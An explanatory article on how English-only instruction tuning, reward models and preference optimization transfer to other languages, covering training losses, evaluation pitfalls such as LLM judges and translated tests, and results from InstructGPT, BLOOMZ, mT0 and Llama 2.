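# How instruction tuning and reward models trained on English carry over to other languages

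## The stages of training and what it means for a skill to cross languages

A chat model is a large language model trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Most of the data for this training is in English, but the resulting models can do much of the same in Spanish, Korean or Arabic, sometimes almost as well as in English and sometimes badly. Researchers call this effect cross-lingual transfer, meaning that training in one language (the source language) changes a model's behavior in another (the target language). The measured size of the effect depends on which stage of training was in English, how much of the target language the model had already been trained on, and who or what grades the answers.

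### Pretraining

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. Much of that text comes from the web, so it includes many languages. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reports that 93% of the words in that model's training text were English. OpenAI had filtered the web pages only for quality. For the earlier GPT-2, it had also filtered for English, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and GPT-2 could translate a little between French and English.

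Models trained mostly on English text are called English-centric. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is another example. *All Languages Matter* (2023) gives its corpus as about 90% English, compared with a rough estimate of 70% for Google's PaLM 2. But a small share of a very large corpus is still a lot of text. In the breakdown of GPT-3's data that *Beyond English* (2025) reproduces, French has 1.8% of the tokens, or about 3.6 billion. Korean has 33 million and Thai 27 million, roughly a hundredth as much. That breakdown counts a language as high-resource if it has more than 0.1% of the tokens and low-resource if it has less than 0.01%. French is therefore high-resource for GPT-3, while Korean and Thai are in the middle group, just above the low-resource cutoff. These terms refer to the amount of text in the pretraining data, regardless of how many people speak the language.

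Even corpora treated as English contain text in other languages. In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language classifier over six such corpora and estimated that each held between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens, including one that had been filtered to remove such text. They then tested models trained on these corpora in dozens of other languages. RoBERTa's performance on word prediction and grammatical tagging rose with the amount of the target language in its corpus (correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 in magnitude), while similarity to English mattered less. This correlation was weaker for the other models, partly because their vocabularies handled some scripts poorly.

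The language mix used to train newer commercial models mostly has to be inferred. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) worked backward from tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, and estimated that French made up 0.3% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 2.9% of the text used to train GPT-4o's. Developers can train a tokenizer on a different mixture from the model, so these figures only hint that later models were trained on more text in languages other than English.

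### Instruction tuning, reward models and optimization

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Post-training is everything the developer does afterward to turn the model into an assistant. The usual order of steps follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT.

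Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, comes first. People (or another model) write good responses to a set of instructions, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. For an instruction x and a response y, training lowers the loss

−log P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response, token by token, given the instruction.

Writing model answers is slow, and people find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one. The next step therefore collects preference data. Ouyang and colleagues showed each rater between four and nine responses to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which they broke up into pairs. From the pairs they trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Its loss for one pair is

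−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the rater preferred, y⁻ the one the rater rejected, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores one point higher than the rejected one, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the rejected one's.

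The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. A reward model trained this way learns to rank responses to the same prompt, but nothing in the loss makes a score of 3.2 for a Spanish answer comparable to a 3.2 for an English answer to a different prompt. Some reward models learn instead from ratings of single responses as good or bad, and their absolute scores are meaningful.

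The developer then uses the scores to improve the assistant. The simplest way is best-of-n: sample n responses from the instruction-tuned model, score each one, and return the highest. The model itself does not change, so best-of-n can only pick from what instruction tuning has made possible. Reinforcement learning does change the model. It adjusts the parameters to maximize the average, over training prompts x and the model's own responses y, of

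r(x, y) − β [ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ].

In this objective, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model it started from, and π(y | x) and π₀(y | x) are the probabilities they assign to the response. The term in brackets measures how far the model has drifted from that copy. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and the constant β sets how heavily drift is penalized. With β at 0.1, a response that has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.3 points of reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a model trained only to maximize the score learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. The reward and the penalty are computed only on prompts in the training set, so if those are all in English, the objective has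 no term for the model's answers in Korean.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs with the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

The loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, but it replaces the score with β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since the start of this stage. Training therefore makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

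Models mostly learn to refuse through the same steps. Developers add harmful requests with polite refusals to the instruction data, and the preference data includes pairs in which the refusal is labeled the better response.

### Three meanings of "English-only"

Researchers call it zero-shot cross-lingual transfer when a training stage improves a model's behavior in a target language despite containing no data in that language. This definition does not specify what the other stages contained, and papers that use the term often test quite different things. (In the GPT-3 paper, "zero-shot" instead means that the prompt contains no worked examples.)

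Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained a reward model on ratings in one language and used it to improve a model in another, such as English ratings for a Spanish summarizer. In their main experiments, the summarizer had already been instruction-tuned on Spanish summaries, so only the reward model's training lacked the target language. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, included a condition in which all post-training was in English. They tuned Llama 2 on only 3,200 English conversations, then tested it in languages from German to Icelandic. To keep stray foreign text out of the data, they used only examples whose language a classifier identified with at least 0.8 confidence.

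The remaining possibility is a model never trained on text in the target language, in pretraining or later. Blevins and Zettlemoyer argue that large English models do not meet this condition, and that building one that does may be impractical because language classifiers miss too much non-English text and the corpora are too big to clean by hand.

| What is claimed | Target language in pretraining | In instruction tuning | In preference data |
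|---|---|---|---|
| One stage was English-only (here, the reward model) | yes | yes | no |
| All post-training was English-only | yes, if only a little | no | no |
| All training was English-only | no | no | no |

The claims in the table get stronger from top to bottom, and evidence for one does not support the next. For example, if an English reward model improves Spanish summaries, that does not show that English examples could have taught a model to summarize in Spanish. Similarly, if Llama 2 answers in German after being tuned only on English, that does not mean it learned German from the English tuning, because its pretraining data already included billions of German tokens.

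### Win rates and human raters

The most common measure of transfer is the win rate. A judge sees two responses to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from a baseline, and picks the better one. Suppose that on 200 Spanish prompts the judge prefers the trained model on 96, prefers the baseline on 64 and calls 40 a tie. If each tie counts as half a win, the win rate is (96 + 20) / 200 = 58%, where 50% would mean no difference. Leaving out ties gives 96 / 160 = 60%, and counting them as losses gives 96 / 200 = 48%, so win rates from papers that treat ties differently are not directly comparable.

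Chance also affects the result. The 95% confidence interval for these numbers runs from about 52% to 64%. With 100 prompts and the same proportions, it would run from 49% to 67% and no longer exclude a tie. Wu and colleagues used 100 prompts per language pair in their human evaluation of best-of-n and 250 in their human evaluation of reinforcement learning.

A win rate also depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues compared each model with its own instruction-tuned starting point in the same language, which measures the gain from one stage. A model could win 70% of such comparisons in a low-resource language and still write poorly in it. Measuring how far the language lags behind English requires grades on a common scale, so Kew and colleagues used a six-point rating of helpfulness.

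Human raters who know the target language are the reference for all of this, though they often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed 73% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' study, raters comparing summaries agreed 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so these rates are not far above chance, and no automatic judge can be expected to match people very closely.

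### Language models as judges

Hiring native-speaking raters in twenty languages is expensive, so most studies of transfer rely on an LLM judge, a strong model that grades other models' outputs. LLM judges work tolerably well in high-resource languages. On the same summaries, GPT-4 agreed with human raters 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish, and PaLM 2 agreed 65% of the time in English and 66% in Spanish, about as often as people agree with each other.

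Evidence for other languages is thinner and less comforting. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judge models the same correct answers in up to 20 languages per task, and 25 languages in all. A reliable judge should reach the same verdict in each language. Consistency was about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and it was worst in low-resource languages. This figure probably overstates the problem, because kappa falls when nearly all verdicts are alike. GPT-3.5 accepted 98% of the correct answers on a reading test but scored only 0.14. On summaries, however, GPT-4o accepted only 66% of the reference texts, and its verdicts differed by language. Newer models have since superseded all five judges.

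*Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-4o chose between a human-written text and a version that had been machine-translated into another language and back. The test covered 200 items in each of 30 languages, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4o preferred the machine version slightly in high-resource languages and much more strongly in low-resource ones. One might expect a model tuned on English to write other languages in translationese, the stilted style of translated text. If the judge prefers that style, it may score such a model higher than a native reader would.

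Few researchers check for such problems where they are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on multilingual or low-resource settings and found that 26 used a judge from OpenAI's GPT family, and ten of those used only GPT judges. In 23 papers, the researchers compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, but in some cases that language was English. The survey also lists faults already known in English, such as favoring longer answers and the judge's own writing, and warns that they are likely to get worse in languages the judge handles poorly.

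### Language agreement

A model may understand a German question but answer it in English, a failure called language confusion. Researchers therefore also report language agreement, the share of responses in the language of the request, which they measure with an automatic language identifier. Language agreement is objective and easy to compute, but it doesn't measure the quality of the responses. Kew and colleagues found responses in low-resource languages that the identifier labeled as the correct language but that were mostly nonsense.

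LLM judges sometimes make the opposite error and overlook that a fluent, helpful answer is in the wrong language. Kew and colleagues therefore gave every such answer the lowest grade, regardless of the judge's rating. On a sentence-simplification task, they multiplied the score by language agreement, so a model that answered half of the German inputs in English lost half its points. These rules make sense for users, but a low score can then mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it has the skill but uses it in English.

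### Translated test sets

The easy way to ask the same questions in several languages is to translate an English test. Kew and colleagues, for example, translated 300 English prompts with GPT-3.5. But translation can make a question wrong or misleading. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) describe a French test of moral judgment in which "Wrong" had become "Faux", which means factually false, and a Slovenian arithmetic problem in which feet had become meters, which spoiled the calculation. Translation errors were associated with drops in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for flaws in the English originals. Some of the apparent gap between English and another language therefore comes from translation errors. These errors hardly changed the ranking of the models,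 so comparisons between two training methods are more reliable than estimates of how much of a skill is lost between languages.

Even a flawlessly translated test would still cover the topics that English speakers ask about. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues ranked 29 models on a translated multiple-choice exam and on tests written from scratch in five Nordic and Baltic languages. Where the local test covered shared school subjects, the two rankings nearly matched (a rank correlation of up to 0.89). The correlation fell to 0.51 for the test of facts about Sweden, but that was also the only test with open-ended answers, which may explain part of the drop. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) cites a related 2025 finding by a different Wu and colleagues that scores on translated tests had a correlation of 0.47 with local people's judgments, compared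 with 0.68 for native tests.

The problem gets worse when both the training data and the test are translated from English. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, tuned eight models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese, either on instructions written by native speakers or on translations of English ones. The models tuned on native data mostly scored higher on tests written in Russian and Chinese, and on a translated reading test in which the model had to produce the answer itself. The difference disappeared on translated mathematics problems and a translated multiple-choice exam, so those two tests alone would have suggested that translated English data was just as good.

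## The first observations: InstructGPT and multitask fine-tuning in 2022

In early 2022, OpenAI's researchers reported that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that made up almost none of its post-training data. They gave a few examples but did not measure the effect. Later that year, another group tested it systematically, using models designed to be multilingual and tasks much narrower than chat.

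### The languages in InstructGPT's training data

Ouyang and colleagues ran a language classifier over their roughly 110,000 prompts. It labeled about 96% of them English, but the researchers estimated the true share at 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. They found small numbers of prompts in at least 20 other languages and listed 36, including Spanish, French, Malayalam and Tibetan. The classifier's figure implies about 4,400 non-English prompts, while the researchers' estimate implies at most about 1,100, an average of some 30 for each language listed.

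The count combines the prompts for all three stages of post-training (about 13,000 for instruction tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning) with those held out for testing, so it doesn't show how much French each stage contained.

There was also little human feedback on the other languages. The raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. OpenAI generally told them to skip anything they lacked the expertise to judge, but they sometimes used a translation service to evaluate simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. A translation can show whether an answer is on topic, but not much about how well the original is written.

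OpenAI probably also trained InstructGPT on text in other languages during reinforcement learning, because it mixed in a sample of GPT-3's pretraining text, about 7% of which was not English. OpenAI added this text because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at several standard tasks, including translation from French to English. The added text reduced the damage, but InstructGPT still translated slightly worse than GPT-3, even though post-training seemed to make it much better at following French instructions.

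### The frog in ancient Greece

The example in the paper is a request, written in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing prompts, also in French, including one for a story about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. This is a reasonable response for a model that continues text, since the request could easily come from a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story, in which the frog jumps into a time machine, lands on a starry night and sets off through the streets of the ancient city.

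Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompt to illustrate the behavior but did not select among the outputs, and they did not count how often the model succeeded. They also noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. The frog prompt partly avoids this problem because it explicitly asks for French, ending with "en français". The paper's main result, that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, came from prompts that were nearly all in English.

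GPT-3 could already do such tasks in French, as in English, if the user prompted it carefully, for instance by showing it a few examples first. After post-training, a plain instruction was enough, at least some of the time. In English, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, but this fell to 71% when the researchers put a well-chosen prefix in front of each GPT-3 prompt. A good prompt thus recovered only part of the gain from tuning. The researchers made no such comparison in French.

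OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), describes the training as having "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had. It argues that post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. It also warns that InstructGPT is biased toward the cultural values of English-speaking people because its training was in English. Those values may carry over to French if instruction following does.

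### Supervision and Leike's question

Ouyang and colleagues thought the French example mattered for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive, so a training method is far more useful if the behavior it teaches extends to inputs that nobody labeled. They saw the same pattern with questions about computer code, which were also rare in the training data. They did not determine how well models would generalize in this way as they became more capable.

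In the French example, instruction-following carried over, but this is not evidence that refusals also carry over to other languages. InstructGPT usually complied even when a request could lead to harm, because OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first during training.

Jan Leike, one of the two leaders of the InstructGPT team, later wrote on Twitter that OpenAI still did not know why its models had generalized in this way, and that he wished someone would figure it out. GPT-3 learned to write French during pretraining, but it is less obvious why training on English instructions should change its response to a French instruction, when the two have few words in common. Most proposed explanations involve internal mechanisms that the model uses for several languages.

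### BLOOMZ and mT0

Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues published the first systematic test, *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, in November 2022. They started from two families of multilingual models, BLOOM and mT5. The largest BLOOM model had 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 350 billion tokens in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. English made up about 30% of that data. The largest mT5 model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens in 101 languages. Unlike GPT-3's developers, the developers of both families deliberately included many languages.

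The researchers tuned these models on large collections of language tasks, such as summarization, question answering and spotting paraphrases. This is a form of instruction tuning called multitask fine-tuning. The examples come from existing datasets, and a template turns each one into an instruction with a correct answer, usually a short one. There were three versions of the training data:

- P3, in which both the examples and the instructions are in English.
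- xP3, in which the examples are in 46 languages (39% of the data is English) but the instructions are still in English.
- xP3mt, which is xP3 with most of the instructions machine-translated into the language of the example.

BLOOM tuned on xP3 is called BLOOMZ, and mT5 tuned on xP3 is called mT0. The researchers also tuned both base models on P3 alone, which is in English. The P3-only version of BLOOMZ is therefore a fairly clean example of English-only post-training on a model already pretrained on the target languages.

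They then tested the models on three kinds of task that were absent from all the training data. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In sentence completion, it picks the more sensible of two continuations. In coreference resolution, it works out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. They computed the probability the model assigned to each possible answer and counted the most probable one as its choice. They repeated this with five wordings of the instruction and reported the median.

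Without tuning, the largest BLOOM model was close to chance on all three. English-only tuning improved its sentence completion in other languages by more than 50%. Chance is 50% on this task, so its accuracy rose from about half to more than three quarters.

### English-only and multilingual tuning compared

The model cards, the documentation published with each model, give scores for individual languages. Hugging Face's *bloomz-p3* covers the English-only version of the 176-billion-parameter model, and its *bloomz* covers the multilingual one. The cards give the result for the best wording of the instruction, so the scores are somewhat higher than the medians in the paper. The table shows accuracy in percent on natural language inference (chance is 33) and on choosing the right ending for a short story (chance is 50).

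| Language | Among BLOOM's 46 languages | Inference, English-only tuning | Inference, multilingual tuning | Story endings, English-only tuning | Story endings, multilingual tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 59.7 | 67.5 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Spanish | yes | 59.3 | 61.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Arabic | yes | 56.7 | 60.7 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| Chinese | yes | 57.0 | 56.9 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Hindi | yes | 55.0 | 60.2 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
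| Swahili | yes | 50.0 | 52.1 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| Russian | no | 50.1 | 54.0 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| Thai | no | 42.3 | 43.8 | – | – |
| Burmese | no | – | – | 52.7 | 52.4 |

The model tuned only on English was nearly as accurate as the one tuned on multiple languages. On the story test, the English-only model averaged 88.1% and the multilingual model 88.6% across the eight non-English languages that were among BLOOM's 46. The corresponding averages on natural language inference were 55.6% and 58.0%.

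Even these small differences may not be due to language. The multilingual data contained more kinds of task and more instructions than P3, and Muennighoff and colleagues credit this variety for the multilingual models' better results in English. On inference, English gained more (almost 8 points) than any other language. On the pronoun test, English, French and Chinese all gained between 8 and 10 points. If the main benefit of the added data had been practice in other languages, English should have gained the least. Translating the same tasks into other languages and changing nothing else would have been a cleaner test of the effect of language.

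The English-only model's scores also fall from Spanish to Swahili to Thai. For the multilingual model, the researchers could not separate the effects of pretraining and tuning, because they had given each language roughly the same share of the tuning data as of the pretraining data. The English-only model's tuning data included none of these three languages, which suggests that the fall in its scores comes from the amount of each language in pretraining.

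### Languages that BLOOM was not meant to learn

BLOOM's developers did not select Russian, Thai or Burmese for its pretraining data, yet the tuned models beat chance in Russian and Thai. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a language classifier over a 1% sample of the corpus, about 51 million documents, and found traces of all three languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer had similarly found other languages in supposedly English corpora. Thai made up 0.006% of the sample, which Muennighoff and colleagues extrapolated to 20 million tokens in the whole corpus. The same calculation gives about 100 million tokens for Russian, at 0.03%, and about 100,000 for Burmese, at 0.00003%. The model tuned only on English chose the right story ending 80% of the time in Russian but was barely above chance in Burmese.

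The Thai result on inference, 42% where guessing gives 33%, is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to beat chance with little or no understanding of the language. For example, sentences that follow from each other might tend to look alike. To check this, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence of each pair into the other. In Thai, the average was 79 when the second sentence followed from the first, 82 when it contradicted it and 83 when it did neither. They judged these differences too small to explain the scores, but the model could have used other shortcuts, such as names and numbers that look the same in many languages.

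mT0 offers a different comparison, because mT5's pretraining deliberately covered many languages that were missing from the tuning data. On inference and on the pronoun test, mT0 did about as well in those languages as in the ones it was tuned on. It did slightly worse on story endings (79% against 82%), and clearly worse on a test of cause and effect (73% against 81%). The two averages cover different languages, however, so some of the gap may come from the choice of languages.

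### Instructions in other languages

In all these results, the instruction was in English, even when the sentences to judge were in Swahili. A Swahili speaker would normally write both in Swahili. When the researchers translated the instructions too, multilingual BLOOMZ lost most of its advantage over guessing on inference, falling from 53.0% to 40.4% with human translations and to 37.6% with machine translations. mT0 fell less, from 48.2% to 45.0% with human translations.

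On the other tests, BLOOMZ's scores fell by less than 3 points when the instructions were machine-translated. This is probably because the possible answers in those tests are already in the target language, so the model can often choose well without relying much on the instruction. In the inference test, the possible answers are short labels like "yes" and "no", which mean little without the instruction and are translated along with it. The inference test is therefore closer to what the frog prompt was meant to illustrate, and transfer was weak on that test.

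Training on machine-translated instructions raised BLOOMZ's inference score with human-translated instructions from 40.4% to 43.9%, but lowered its score with English instructions by 4 points. It did not help in languages outside BLOOM's 46, where the model scored 35.7% with translated instructions, compared with 36.5% for the version trained only on English instructions.

Like InstructGPT, BLOOMZ tended to answer non-English prompts in English. In one example, it answered a non-English question about a review of *Star Wars* correctly, but in English. Naming the desired language in the prompt usually fixed this, and the model card includes this advice for users who want an answer in Telugu.

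### Short answers and open-ended chat

Multitask fine-tuning did not reliably improve writing, which is a very different task from picking the more probable of two endings. As training went on, scores on comprehension tasks kept rising, while scores on translation and summarization jumped at first and then declined. Muennighoff and colleagues traced the decline to the training data, in which most answers were a single sentence or less. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter BLOOMZ translated long legal texts between English and French. Its translations averaged 122 characters, compared with 1,965 for the reference translations, and scored zero on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers forced the model to write at least 768 tokens, the score rose to 9, which is still poor.

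Tuning also hurt programming. The untuned BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of coding problems on the first try, compared with 6.1% after tuning on P3, which contains no code, and 12.1% after tuning on xP3, which does. Leaving code out of the tuning data did far more damage than leaving out Spanish or Hindi appeared to do, though only the coding test required the model to generate text.

Ouyang and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of training data in English. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers used its models for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. When they tuned GPT-3 on a dataset closely related to P3, raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model in 79% of comparisons. A model can therefore do well on tasks like those in the BLOOMZ study and still be a mediocre assistant, even in English. The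 BLOOMZ study showed that English-only tuning improves how a multilingual model chooses among answers in other languages. Later experiments, including Kew and colleagues' work with Llama 2, tested whether such tuning also produces good open-ended answers.

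## Instruction tuning on English alone

Llama 2 is a harder test of English-only tuning than BLOOM, because its pretraining text was overwhelmingly English. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned it on English instructions and had native or fluent speakers grade its open-ended answers in French, Portuguese and Russian. Most answers were in the right language, fluent and on topic, but they contained more factual errors than the English ones. Studies of newer models, up to October 2026, still find lower accuracy outside English. The gap ranges from about 4 points to more than 15, depending mainly on the base model.

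### Models, data and graders

Chirkova and Nikoulina started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and from TowerBase-7B, which is the smaller Llama 2 pretrained further on a balanced mixture of ten languages. They used two English instruction datasets. Dolly has 15,000 crowdsourced examples of tasks such as brainstorming and question answering. LIMA has only 1,000 examples, which its creators selected carefully to show that a small dataset is enough in English. For comparison, they also machine-translated Dolly into the three other languages and trained some models on all four versions.

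Most runs used full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter. One used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small additions called adapters. Most of a model's parameters are in large matrices. For each matrix W that it adapts, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. A matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536. LoRA therefore needs much less memory, but it can change the model in fewer ways.

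The test set had 113 instructions spread evenly over 25 kinds of task, such as writing an email or suggesting a recipe. GPT-3.5 graded every answer, and people graded the answers to 30 of the instructions for each model and language. Both scored six criteria from 0 to 2: helpfulness, correct language, fluency, factual accuracy, logical coherence and harmlessness. Answers in the wrong language counted only toward the correct-language score, whereas Kew and colleagues had given them the lowest grade overall. The other five scores therefore cover only answers in the user's language.

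### The main model's scores

The main model was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, fully fine-tuned on English Dolly. The columns for other languages average French, Portuguese and Russian.

| Criterion | People, English | People, other languages | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.82 | 1.61 |
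| Correct language | 2.00 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Fluency | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.78 | 1.55 |
| Logical coherence | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| Harmlessness | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the human scores, helpfulness and factual accuracy fell the most, and the researchers attribute much of the loss in helpfulness to factual errors. Empty advice also made answers less helpful, as when a user asked in Russian how to install a window blind and the model said to follow the instructions that came with it. Harmlessness scores were near perfect, but they are weak evidence about refusals because the test consisted of ordinary requests.

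Different people graded each language, so stricter graders could account for part of the gap. Human graders gave the French answers 1.33 for factual accuracy and the Russian answers 1.63, while GPT-3.5 gave them 1.66 and 1.65. But GPT-3.5, which graded all four languages, also rated the English answers more accurate, though by a smaller margin. Russian had the lowest human score for fluency (1.59, compared with 1.90 for French), partly because the model sometimes made up Russian words.

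### Less data, smaller models and translated data

The next table shows how the human scores in the three other languages changed when Chirkova and Nikoulina varied the setup.

| Base model | Tuning | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Correct language | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly, English | 1.35 | 1.46 | 1.87 | 1.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | LIMA, English | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
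| Llama 2 13B | Dolly, English, with LoRA | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly, four languages | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly, English | 1.19 | 1.42 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| TowerBase-7B | Dolly, English | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.89 | 1.94 |
| TowerBase-7B | Dolly, four languages | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.92 | 1.78 |

The small differences are not reliable, because with 30 answers per language, changing one grade from 2 to 0 moves that language's average by 0.07. In English, the graders rated the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 more helpful than the larger one (1.87 against 1.77).

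The effect of LIMA is too large to dismiss in this way. The LIMA model was nearly as helpful as the main model in English (1.60), but when prompted in other languages it often answered in English or wrote incoherent text. Chirkova and Nikoulina got similar results with a reduced version of Dolly, which suggests that the size of the dataset mattered more than its content. But they kept the number of training steps the same, so the model also saw each example in the smaller dataset more often. Either the lack of variety or the repetition could have made the model worse at responding in other languages.

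GPT-3.5's ratings largely failed to reflect this problem. GPT-3.5 rated the LIMA model's helpfulness in the other languages at 1.52, while people rated it at 0.94. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's known bias toward long answers, since the LIMA model wrote much longer ones.

A large English dataset can also do harm if it is narrow. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) tuned Qwen3, a newer 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on about 650,000 English examples of detecting and countering hate speech. The tuned model classified hate speech in other languages less well than before, and it did worst in Arabic and Hindi. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each of the 36 datasets classified about as well as the original model and was much better at rewriting toxic text politely. Part of the improvement in rewriting came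 from keeping to the language of the text, which the untuned model had often translated into English. Dolly was large enough for Llama 2 to avoid the worst overfitting, but these results give no reason to expect that more English data always helps.

LoRA reduced helpfulness from 1.35 to 1.14 but left the correct-language score unchanged. Other methods that train few parameters may also work. *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (A, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that keep the model's own weights fixed and learn a short prefix of numbers, which the model processes along with the input. The researchers trained on English, tested in more than 35 languages, and reported consistent improvements from training only 1.23 million parameters.

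Training on translated instructions raised the correct-language score to 1.96, but it lowered helpfulness and did not improve factual accuracy. Poor translations may partly explain this. Chirkova and Nikoulina used the translation system NLLB. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) avoided it in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* because such systems learn mostly from single sentences and struggle with more complex inputs. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that well-written French instructions would have helped.

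Chirkova and Nikoulina also conclude that multilingual pretraining did not improve factual accuracy, but their human and GPT-3.5 ratings conflict. People rated TowerBase below the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (1.31 against 1.42), while GPT-3.5 rated it higher (1.59 against 1.45). Later results from more models support GPT-3.5's ranking.

### The learning rate

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model's parameters. Chirkova and Nikoulina trained every configuration at three learning rates, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. They chose among the rates by automatically checking whether the answers were in the right language, correctly spelled and relevant to the request.

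For full fine-tuning, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ worked best. At 10⁻⁶ the model learned too little, and in some languages its answers were less often relevant. At 10⁻⁴ it overfitted to English, so it answered in the wrong language more often and mixed languages within an answer. LoRA, by contrast, worked best at 10⁻⁴. With LIMA, the model overfitted at all three rates.

This is probably because large changes to the parameters can lower the loss on English text while damaging the model's French. A developer who checked only English answers could easily miss the damage, since even the LIMA model did well in English. Chirkova and Nikoulina avoided this by checking answers in all four languages. Their training data was entirely English, but they needed prompts in the other languages to choose the learning rate. Once they had chosen it this way, they found that answers in the wrong language were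 rare, which contradicts some earlier work.

### Combined instructions and failed tasks

Chirkova and Nikoulina added requests for a particular length, format or style to their test instructions and counted how often the English-tuned model met them. It met them 65% of the time in Russian and 62% in English, although its answers were less helpful overall in Russian (1.31 against 1.49).

The model mostly had the same strengths and weaknesses in Russian and English. It wrote in a scientific style 92% of the time in each, and it usually handled two questions in a row (86% in Russian, 93% in English). It rarely capitalized first letters as instructed (7% in each). One exception was formatting the answer as an HTML page, which it did 57% of the time in English but only 14% in Russian. Another was answering in a third language, which it did 79% of the time when asked in Russian and 47% when asked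 in English. Some of these percentages come from as few as a dozen prompts.

The model failed at some kinds of task more often in other languages than in English. It had trouble suggesting rhymes, rewriting sentences and following a given word pattern, though it could list synonyms or words that begin with a given letter. It also made more calculation errors. When asked to explain sports popular in the United States, it described the rules well in English but often invented them in other languages.

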